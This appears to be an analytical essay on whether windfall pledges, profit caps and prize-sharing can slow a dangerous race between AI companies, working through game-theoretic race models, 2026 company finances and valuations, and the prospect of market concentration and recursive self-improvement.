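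Suppose the winner must give half the prize away and neither firm cares about the gift. Winning is worth V/2, so each firm spends V/8, or $125 billion. But if the winner values controlling the gift as much as its own profit, winning is worth V again and each firm's spending returns to V/4.

In general, each firm spends a quarter of the difference between what winning and losing are worth to it.

| What happens to a $1 trillion prize | Worth of winning | Worth of losing | Each firm spends |
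|---|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps everything | $1 trillion | $0 | $250 billion |
| Half goes to a cause neither firm values | $500 billion | $0 | $125 billion |
| Half goes to a cause both firms value like profit, whoever wins | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $125 billion |
| The winner directs half and values it like profit | $1 trillion | $0 | $250 billion |
| As above, but the loser also hates how the winner uses the money | $1 trillion | −$250 billion | $313 billion |
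| The winner pays a quarter to the loser | $750 billion | $250 billion | $125 billion |

A gift from the winner weakens the race by making winning less attractive, as long as the gift is worth about the same to both firms, even if they value it highly. Paying the rival is twice as effective per dollar, because it also makes losing more attractive.

These figures assume that both firms sign. If only one firm promises half its prize to a cause it doesn't value, it spends $111 billion and its rival spends $222 billion. Its chance of winning falls to one third, and its expected profit falls from $250 billion to $56 billion. Even if both sign, each expects a profit of only $125 billion. A firm that cared only about money would therefore not sign such a pledge to calm the race. A firm would need some other reason to sign, such as fear of a disaster.

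### The chief executive's prize

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the winner might still value the money given away. A chief executive normally controls little of a company's profit, because the board oversees dividends and large acquisitions, and even a founder may own only about 10 percent of the shares. If a pledge left the choice of causes to management, the chief executive could direct half the profit, which would otherwise have gone to shareholders. They could not spend it on themselves, but a rich person with strong political interests might value it almost as much as their own money.

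The effect on incentives can be large. Suppose a company wins the $1 trillion prize and its founder owns 10 percent of the shares. Without a pledge, the founder's stake is worth $100 billion. If the company has pledged half the prize, the stake falls to $50 billion, but the founder also directs $500 billion of gifts. The pledge then makes winning more attractive if the founder values directing a dollar of gifts at more than 10 cents of their own money. For a hired chief executive with 1 percent of the shares, the threshold is one cent.

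The post also pointed out that technology executives often disagree about politics, so a rival might race harder to keep the money from an opponent. A rival who owned a little of the winner through an index fund would also receive smaller dividends, and so would have less consolation for losing.

A commenter replied that the 2020 report would hand the money to a trust that the developer does not control. This is a good answer in principle, because a trust with the same purposes whoever wins is worth the same to both firms. The post's author replied that the criticism was of how firms were likely to carry out the idea. No firm had set up a binding trust, and managers would probably have a lot of influence over who ran one. The author doubted that board oversight would help much, because founders dominate many technology boards. The post suggested that all firms agree on the same beneficiaries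 in advance.

The 2026 funds give this worry some support. Anthropic planned to own its Public Benefit Fund outright, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's first directors also sat on the company's board. Though neither arrangement is a Windfall Clause, both leave people close to the winner in control of the donated money.

### Adding the risk of disaster

The contest example measures how hard firms race, not how dangerous the race is. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, address the danger directly, by adding a pledge to a 2016 model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The race works as follows:

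1. Each firm has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each firm chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so safety slows it down.
3. The firm with the highest score wins. Its safety level is also the probability that the world avoids a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing.
4. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, which the researchers call enmity, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

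The losers receive no money. Their 1 − e represents how much they prefer a rival's safe win to a disaster.

Suppose the leading firm has a capability of 1.5, its rival has 1.3, both know this, and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its lead of 0.2 divided by e, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, its rival would gain by overtaking it. At 0.4, the rival could win only with a safety level just below 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Losing would give it the same payoff, since it would have a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster and a safe loss is worth half as much as a safe win.

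Under the pledge, the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. All firms regard the gift as a fraction d as bad as a disaster, so a d of 0 means that they value it as highly as winning. The pledge makes the firms behave as if enmity were

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

With d at 0.4, the example gives these results.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
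|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 14% | 44% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader gains from giving money away only if the pledge is large enough to make its prize much more likely to survive. The lone developer in the $500-task example would pay about 14 percent of its profit under the 2020 windfall function, which would raise the chance of avoiding disaster by only four percentage points.

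### When firms would sign, and whether they would stay

Bova and colleagues first consider firms that choose a pledge before they know their own capabilities. The firms sign if the pledge raises their expected payoff. If they pledge the whole prize, the race becomes perfectly safe and each firm gets 1 − d. The next table applies the researchers' formulas to four races. Its last column shows the highest d at which the firms would still pledge everything.

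| Firms | Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster with no pledge | Highest d at which firms pledge everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 38% | 0.66 |

The first row is the paper's main example. In the other rows, the race is more dangerous and firms will accept a gift they like less. With five firms, they would sign even if they preferred a rival winning to funding the chosen causes.

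The paper then considers firms that learn each other's capabilities. A leader that knows its position will often accept a pledge just large enough to make the race safe. In the example with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, such a pledge exists if d is at most 0.71. The paper concludes that firms would rarely want to leave an earlier pledge. A leader might want to weaken it but would still prefer it to none.

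The paper's payoffs support that conclusion only for close races. In its main example, where d is 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 by staying in the pledge if both firms have pledged everything. Without the pledge, its payoff would equal its safety level, which exceeds 0.6 whenever its lead is more than 0.3. The lead is that large in 72 percent of races between two firms and 44 percent of races between five.

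With two firms, those 72 percent of cases include the 56 percent of all races in which the leader is so far ahead that it would be perfectly safe without the pledge, which only costs it money. In the other 16 percent, abandoning the pledge would bring back some risk of disaster, but a smaller pledge would suit the leader better and still keep the race safe. So renegotiation would threaten the beneficiaries' money more than safety. The beneficiaries would need a contract that firms could not escape, and Leike doubted anyone could write one.

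The results also depend on some strong assumptions. Firms choose their safety level only once. A disaster hurts all of them equally, and no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the winner always pays. The pledge takes a flat share of the prize, unlike the 2020 schedule.

The assumption that matters most for the objection about chief executives is that each firm values the gift equally, whoever wins. If the winner valued directing the gift as much as profit, and the loser disliked the gift as much as it disliked the rival's profit, the pledge would have no effect, and the chance of avoiding disaster in the example would stay at 40 percent however much the firms pledged.

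### Paying the rival

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the loser receives a share S of the prize. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally whoever caused it, so a player comparing the two roles ignores its size. A larger potential disaster therefore does not discourage either player from rushing. Each deploys once the prize reaches

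I / (π × (1 − 2S))

where I is the cost of deploying and π is the chance that the system is safe. Suppose that I is 1 and π is 80 percent. Without sharing, the players deploy once the prize is worth 1.25. If a catastrophe would cost each of them 10, they should jointly wait until the prize is worth 6.25. They will do so if the loser gets 40 percent. If a catastrophe would cost each of them 100, the loser has to get about 49 percent, and at 50 percent the rush disappears entirely.

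The paper calls this arrangement a windfall clause, but the clause O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 would pay an independent distributor. It would not guarantee a losing firm any money, let alone 40 percent of the prize.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model in which three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In the baseline, a prize that only the winner gets makes up half of what the laboratories together stand to gain. Gan sets the model up so that, in this case, each laboratory devotes half of its computing power to this research and the race carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the prize makes up a quarter of the total gains, the laboratories cut research to 8.4 percent of their computing power and the risk falls to 49 percent. If it makes up three quarters, research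 rises to 95 percent and the risk to 81 percent.

These results support the hope that a smaller prize means a slower race, but the cut has to be large. If everything else the laboratories stand to gain stays the same, the winner's prize must shrink by two thirds to go from half of the total to a quarter. The effect sizes depend heavily on the starting assumptions, including the 75 percent, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When Gan lowers it to 25 percent, the contest for the prize explains 44 percent of the extra risk from racing, down from 65 percent. Sharing the prize doesn't address the rest of that risk, which comes from each laboratory ignoring most of the danger it creates for the others.

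### Caps and the AGI clause

OpenAI claimed a similar benefit for its caps in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It said that without a limit on returns, it would have a reason to chase ever larger profits, even at the risk of releasing a catastrophically dangerous system. It added that its nonprofit could cancel what the company owed shareholders if safety required it.

The cap would have weakened investors' interest in the largest prizes. Leaving aside the annual increases, Microsoft could receive at most $92 billion under the 2023 terms, whether OpenAI earned $1 trillion or $4 trillion, so it had no financial reason to want OpenAI to take extra risks for the additional $3 trillion. But it still had good reason to want OpenAI to earn the first few hundred billion dollars, which would have required beating strong competitors.

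The cap did not reduce the founders' interest in control. Any money above the caps would go to the nonprofit, so a founder who could direct the nonprofit would be in the position of the chief executive in the forum post. In March 2019 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three of the eight board seats, too few to direct the money on their own. How much the cap weakened the leaders' motive to race therefore depended on how independent the other directors were.

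The AGI clause probably increased OpenAI's reason to race. Suppose AGI would be worth $1 trillion to OpenAI if it alone could sell it, but $700 billion if Microsoft could sell it too. In a contest with a rival that expects a $1 trillion prize, OpenAI would spend about $170 billion without the clause and $250 billion with it. OpenAI could also gain exclusive rights by declaring AGI early, and the Charter's definition did not require the system to be safe. If OpenAI had kept AGI off the market, as the clause allowed, the clause would have reduced its reason to race, because winning would have brought in less money.

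### Stopping to help a competitor

In its Charter, OpenAI gives a more radical answer to the race, promising to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI dealt with the financial side of that promise by accepting that a merger might leave its investors with nothing.

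In the contest example, an investor in a firm that stopped racing and received nothing would give up an expected profit of $250 billion. But ending the race would save the two firms $500 billion in spending. The remaining firm could pay its former rival $300 billion, which would leave both better off than racing. Investors in the firm that stopped would have to receive nothing only if the leading project could not or would not pay.

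The promise looks even better in the model that Bova and colleagues used. If the firm with a capability of 1.3 stops, the leader can be perfectly safe and still win. The leader's payoff rises from 0.4 to 1 and the other firm's from 0.2 to 0.5, though neither firm gives any money away. But the firm that stopped would then be tempted to start again. Once the leader has slowed down, its rival could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.8 and get a payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader can rely on the promise only if something prevents the rival from breaking it.

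The Charter's promise is weak here because OpenAI decides whether a competitor is value-aligned and close enough to AGI, and it left the promise out of the new company's certificate of incorporation. It does not appear to have announced that any competitor meets the test. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement published in April, does not repeat the promise. In it, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could lead to a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to helping a competitor win.

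### What people do in experiments and in practice

No experiment has tested a windfall pledge between AI companies, and the laboratory evidence on sharing prizes is mixed. Cason and colleagues had volunteers compete for money under different rules. People put in the most effort when the best performer took everything, as theory predicts. Theory also predicts equal effort whether performance determines each person's chance of winning the whole prize or their share of it. In practice, people usually put in more effort than predicted under both of these rules, but a little less when they shared the prize than when they competed for a chance to win all of it.

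*Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) found in an experiment that sharing the prize in proportion to achievement attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement. In the simple contest, two firms that each pledge half of a $1 trillion prize spend $250 billion in total, but five such firms would spend $400 billion. New entrants could therefore undo much of the reduction in spending, though the total would stay below the $500 billion that two firms spend without a pledge. Sharing the prize among the competitors is more likely to attract entrants than giving part of it to outsiders.

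*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence about why people cut corners. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played an AI race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

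Players chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. The most robust result was that they were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance. The experiment supports the idea that people race because they fear losing, but the prize stayed the same throughout, so the results do not show that a smaller prize would stop them.

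The companies' own behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI released ChatGPT and took $13 billion from Microsoft while its caps were in force, so the caps did not keep it out of the race, but nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without them. When it removed the caps in 2025, Altman cited the number of strong competitors, which suggests that competition influenced the caps more than they reduced it.

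On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It does not change the prize for winning the race, limit the speed of development or set penalties. Gan expects that it could make development somewhat safer but would not slow the race, because each laboratory still has as much to gain by arriving first. A laboratory that slowed down alone would not slow the race much either. In the model, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three laboratories slowed down as much, the risk would fall to 6 percent.

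## How concentrated AI profits are and could become

Sharing a prize can calm a race only if the prize is large and one firm stands to win most of it. The OpenAI and Windfall Clause terms include dollar figures for that prize, which can be compared with the profits and prices of 2026.

### Three prizes on one scale

The 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to profits of about $100 billion, earned once. Investors, staff and the nonprofit had claims on OpenAI worth $275 billion, also payable once. Windfall profits begin at 1 percent of GWP every year, about $1.2 trillion at present. (The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts GWP at $126.3 trillion this year, so the exact threshold is nearer $1.26 trillion.)

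Treating a single sum as an investment makes it comparable with a yearly one. At 10 percent a year, $100 billion yields $10 billion a year forever. The last column of the table uses the chipmaker Nvidia's after-tax profit, about $226 billion in the year to 25 October 2026.

| Arrangement | Its figure | Equivalent yearly income | Time Nvidia would need to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient AGI, 2023 | $100 billion, once | $10 billion | 5 months |
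| All claims on OpenAI, 2023 | $275 billion, once | $27.5 billion | 15 months |
| Start of windfall profits, 2020 | $1.2 trillion, every year | $1.2 trillion | Out of reach at over five times its profit |

The Windfall Clause's threshold is 120 times the AGI test and 44 times the claims. At least one company now earns profits on the scale OpenAI and Microsoft were planning for, but no company has ever reached the windfall threshold.

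Suppose a developer began with the $330 billion of claims that OpenAI may have owed by January 2025, then earned $226 billion a year for ten years and paid it all out. Even if every claim grew by 20 percent a year, the developer would pay them off in the second year, and its nonprofit would receive about $1.9 trillion over the decade. A firm that had signed the Windfall Clause and earned the same profits would owe about $11 billion over the same period.

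Nvidia's total adds net income of $43.0 billion and $58.3 billion for the two quarters to April (Nvidia 2026) to the $59.7 billion and $65.3 billion it later reported for the next two. Its operating income, which is closer to the pre-tax profit that the Windfall Clause counts, was $239 billion, or 0.19 percent of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues found that in 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1 percent of GWP.

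Nvidia's operating income was 115 percent higher in the latest quarter than a year earlier. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass 1 percent of gross world product in about two years. That would require Nvidia's customers, many of which are losing money on AI, to keep doubling their spending.

Google's parent, Alphabet, may match Nvidia's total profit for the year. Roytburg's *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* (2026) reported that Alphabet earned $112.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but $77.1 billion of that came from a rise in the value of shares it owned, mainly in Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported that its shareholdings lost value in the next quarter and its profit fell to $26.5 billion. Under a Windfall Clause that counted such gains, Alphabet's payments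 would depend partly on a competitor's share price.

### How much of the value developers keep

AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it would almost certainly create enough value for a windfall. Workers earn roughly half of gross world product, or about $60 trillion a year. A system that could do half of that work could substitute for $30 trillion of labor a year, and a windfall equals 4 percent of that amount.

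Economists disagree much more about what weaker systems will add. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely, and that the expected gains assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools. Tools are affordable when their makers keep only a small part of their value to users, so the conditions that make AI most valuable to the economy also tend to limit developers' profits.

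The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that US innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the social value of their innovations. He estimated that they keep about 7 percent at first, and that their profit then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as competitors catch up.

For example, suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever. The innovator earns $7 in the first year and 20 percent less each year after that. At a discount rate of 9 percent, the innovator's profits are worth about $24 today, or 2.2 percent of the innovation's total value of $1,111.

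If AI developers also kept 2.2 percent of the value they created, AI would have to create about $55 trillion of value a year, nearly half of GWP, for them to earn $1.2 trillion. That profit would be a windfall only if one firm collected all of it. For three firms to earn $1.2 trillion each, AI would have to create about $164 trillion a year, more than the world now produces. The $100 billion in the Microsoft contract would require only $4.5 trillion of value in total, over any number of years.

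The advantage from any particular AI capability seems to disappear much faster than 20 percent a year. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

A 13-fold fall is a 92 percent drop. If the innovator's profit in the example shrank that fast, the innovator would keep about 0.6 percent of the value. The comparison is rough, because developers' own costs fall too, and those that keep releasing better models always have something new to sell.

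But AGI could differ from the innovations that Nordhaus studied. His figure is an average for a whole economy, and many innovations are easy to copy once they are on sale. An AI developer can keep its model on its own computers and sell only the answers, although competitors can still train their own models on those answers.

A developer with AGI could also use the system in its own businesses instead of selling access. It could set up a law firm or drug company, charge slightly less than its competitors and keep the difference between its price and its costs. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a milder version of this, the "Cannibalization Effect", between AI model makers and the businesses that build agents on their models.

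Most importantly, AGI might stop competitors from catching up. If the leader's system improved itself faster than others could copy it, the leader's profits might not shrink at all. In the example, an innovator whose share never shrank would keep the full 7 percent of the value. The lone developer in the $500-task example, charging $400, would keep 80 percent.

For now, Nvidia, a supplier rather than a developer, makes the largest profits from AI. Its gross profit in its latest quarter was about $87 billion, five times Anthropic's entire revenue. OpenAI's caps applied only to OpenAI's investors and staff, so they could not have applied to any of this money. The Windfall Clause could apply to it only if Nvidia signed. O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind firms that build or use AI systems capable of generating a windfall, so the clause is a loose fit for a company that sells the hardware.

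### How many firms would divide the profits

O'Keefe and colleagues thought AI might become a natural global oligopoly, with one or a few dominant firms, because AI has economies of scale and its systems are general.

*The International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that AI has economies of scale because a developer spends a great deal before it sells anything, but then spends little on each query. If a model costs $10 billion to build and one cent per query to run, the average cost per query is 11 cents at 100 billion queries and two cents at a trillion. A smaller rival with an equally good model would have to charge more or lose money.

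Later economists have reached similar conclusions more cautiously. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) found large economies of scale and scope in AI models that might lead to greater concentration, but they described competition among the leading companies as fierce. In a summary for INET, an economics institute, Korinek wrote that the market was "incredibly dynamic", with at least 14 companies as of October 2024.

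*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* presents a model in which data determines how concentrated AI profits become. Customers' use of an AI system produces data that improves it, which attracts more customers. Concentration depends on how strong this loop is compared with how quickly old data loses its value. For example, if a firm gains 10 units of useful data a year and a quarter of its stock goes stale each year, the stock levels off at 40 units. If only a tenth goes stale, it levels off at 100.

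In the model, the market tips toward a natural monopoly above a certain threshold. The paper argues that AI has been moving toward this threshold as developers rely less on public text and more on human feedback and AI-generated data. It proposes a tax on data or a duty to share it. The argument is theoretical, and the leading laboratories were still closely matched at the end of 2026 despite years of training on such data.

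Even a few competitors can greatly reduce profits. Economists often show this with Augustin Cournot's model, in which each firm decides how much to sell and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. The table assumes that a monopolist would earn $4 trillion a year, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and all firms have the same costs.

| Number of equal firms | Profit of all firms | Profit of each firm | Each firm's profit as a share of GWP |
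|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 trillion | $4 trillion | 3.3% |
| 2 | $3.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 1.5% |
| 3 | $3 trillion | $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| 5 | $2.2 trillion | $444 billion | 0.4% |
| 10 | $1.3 trillion | $132 billion | 0.1% |
| 25 | $592 billion | $24 billion | 0.02% |

With three firms, none would reach the windfall threshold, though together they would earn three quarters of a monopolist's profit. Even with ten firms, each would earn the $100 billion specified in the Microsoft contract in about nine months.

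*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a similar calculation to study when AI profits could pay for sharing the gains with the public. Firms' pricing power changes most when a monopoly becomes a small oligopoly, and less when the number of firms grows from ten to 25. The paper places today's AI industry much closer to a concentrated oligopoly than to perfect competition. In its model, concentration makes sharing easier to fund because profits are larger. According to the paper, this does not justify monopoly, because the calculation leaves out consumers' losses and the dangers of depending on a few companies.

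Cournot's model may overstate profits if the products are nearly identical, because two firms that undercut each other can drive the price down to cost. But AI companies have to secure computing power years ahead, and David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which first build limited capacity and then compete on price can end up charging the same prices as in Cournot's model. A shortage of computing power would therefore make the comfortable profits in the $500-task example more likely, while a surplus would make a price war more likely.

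*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the price war is more likely. It predicts that AI models will become a commodity and that most of the value will go to the businesses that use them, as happened with earlier kinds of infrastructure. On this view, today's valuations depend on a near-monopoly over general intelligence that nobody will get.

### Close competitors in late 2026

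Evidence from late 2026 fits the "many great AI companies" of Altman's May 2025 letter better than his earlier fear that one company might capture nearly everything. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied on its benchmark index, but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead when Epoch graded both models by hand on tasks from its own work.

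Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, led this group. A free model that is months behind limits how long a leading company can charge high prices. The lone developer in the $500-task example could charge $400 only until someone released an open-weight model that did the task well enough.

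The commercial lead has also passed from OpenAI to Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was more than twice Anthropic's. Anthropic had overtaken it by the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was reportedly $10 billion. Part of the gap is due to accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Counted that way, OpenAI's annualized revenue in September was about $70 billion, close to Anthropic's.

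Neither company was making much money. The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Constantin reported that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and that its revenue at the end of November was nearly 20 percent below target. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) cited Reuters reports that the company did not expect a profit until 2030.

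Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026). The company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges and pay in shares, its margin was 15 percent.

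Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, but its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so price competition had not yet hurt it much. Losses during a period of rapid investment are weak evidence about eventual profits. Anthropic and OpenAI are spending on models and data centres that they hope will be profitable later, as a company expecting a windfall would.

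### Why the field could narrow

In 2019 OpenAI estimated that AGI would cost around $10 billion, which is tiny next to the spending commitments large AI companies have since made. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed commitments worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and data centres, according to its amended stock market filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI had more than $665 billion of such commitments in July, according to Deutscher (2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Alphabet's commitments came to $1.08 trillion, though some may not be for AI (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

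Very few organisations can make promises of this size. Williams (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. He estimated that Anthropic would need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. If the market cannot support several companies with revenue on that scale, some will have to merge or give up.

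High fixed costs can also keep prices low for a long time. A company that must pay for its data centres whether or not anyone uses them has a reason to accept any price above the cost of running them. Until a competitor leaves the market, the result could look more like the price war than the oligopoly.

Shareholdings between competitors make ownership more concentrated than a list of laboratories suggests. By July Google had invested $13.3 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $30 billion more, according to Roytburg. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud computing services. If Anthropic won the AGI prize, Google's shareholders would receive part of it, because Google is both a part-owner and a supplier. These ties should also weaken Google's incentive to undercut Anthropic, though they haven't stopped the two from competing.

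### What a trillion-dollar valuation implies

Investors are paying prices that make sense only if profits become very large. The funding round that Deutscher described valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. By 4 December, Fortune reported, the shares were about 45 percent above their offer price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

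The profit that would justify OpenAI's price can be worked out as follows:

1. Suppose that OpenAI pays nothing to shareholders before 2031, since it reportedly expects no profit until 2030.
2. Investors want 12 percent a year. Over the four years to the end of 2030, $1.25 trillion has to grow to about $1.97 trillion.
3. From 2031 OpenAI pays out all its profits, which grow by 4 percent a year forever. The value of such a stream is the first year's profit divided by the gap between 12 percent and 4 percent, which is 8 percent.
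4. The profit in 2031 therefore has to be 8 percent of $1.97 trillion, or about $157 billion.

OpenAI's required profit is $110 billion if investors want 10 percent a year and $240 billion if they want 15 percent. Both figures rise if OpenAI has to sell new shares to cover its losses, because current investors would then own less of the company. Under the original assumptions, Anthropic's required profit is about $277 billion at a valuation of $2.2 trillion.

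The IMF expects GWP to reach $158.4 trillion in 2031. OpenAI's $157 billion would be about 0.1 percent of that, roughly where payments under the Windfall Clause begin. If investors were certain OpenAI would earn 1 percent of GWP in 2031, the same method would value it at about $12.6 trillion, ten times its price.

But $157 billion is an average over all possible outcomes. The table shows three sets of beliefs that would each justify that price, and what a company on the Windfall Clause's 2020 schedule would owe if things went well.

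| Belief about 2031 | Profit if things go well | Windfall Clause payment that year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is certain to succeed | $157 billion | Nothing |
| It has a 50 percent chance, and otherwise earns nothing | $315 billion | $1.6 billion |
| It has a 10 percent chance, and otherwise earns nothing | $1.57 trillion | $14 billion |

Investors paying OpenAI's price could therefore be expecting another very large technology company or betting on a small chance of a windfall. But at any of the rates of return above, the average profit they expect for 2031 alone is more than the $100 billion that OpenAI's 2023 contract used as a sign of AGI.

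The prices are also uncertain. According to Constantin, OpenAI was having trouble raising the rest of its $20 billion round at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Nearly all of that valuation depends on profits after 2030, yet in December Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff to plan six months ahead because "two years is an eternity in AI".

### Why parity now may not last

The laboratories are closely matched while people still do much of the work of improving AI, but that might change if AI systems took over. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes leading companies as both hoping for and fearing a process in which each system designs and builds its successor. It adds that such a process might also produce important growth short of an explosion.

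Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Their measure of technology is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. The condition in their basic model is

a + b × c > 1

where a is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent, b is the percentage by which it rises when AI capabilities rise by 1 percent, and c is the percentage by which capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1 percent. The first term is usually well below 1, because new ideas get harder to find.

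Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.6 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so progress slows unless companies keep adding people and computers. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, b rises to 1.2 and the total to 1.1, and progress then speeds up by itself.

Using data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. The actual figure was about 9 percent, but it had been rising. The researchers stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its November filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

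Faster progress would turn a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. If one laboratory is six months ahead of another and both laboratories' systems become twice as good every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. The same six months make it 4 times as good if systems double in ability every three months, and 64 times as good if they double every month. An open-weight model a few months behind the leader would be a close substitute with yearly doubling but a poor one with monthly doubling.

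Some of the bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues describe could prevent this. Research may need more experiments than the available computers can run, or more good data than anyone has. AI might also improve much faster on benchmarks than at the work customers pay for. If computing power is the main constraint, the several companies with the largest commitments would benefit. The followers' research would also speed up once their own systems were good enough.

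A large lead in ability would also be worth more in some markets than in others. A customer who needs a correct tax return has no reason to pay extra for a system 64 times as good as one that already gets it right. In financial trading or the search for a patentable drug, a slightly better system can take most of the profit. Several developers could keep sharing the income from routine work after AGI, while one of them earned a fortune from trading and inventions.
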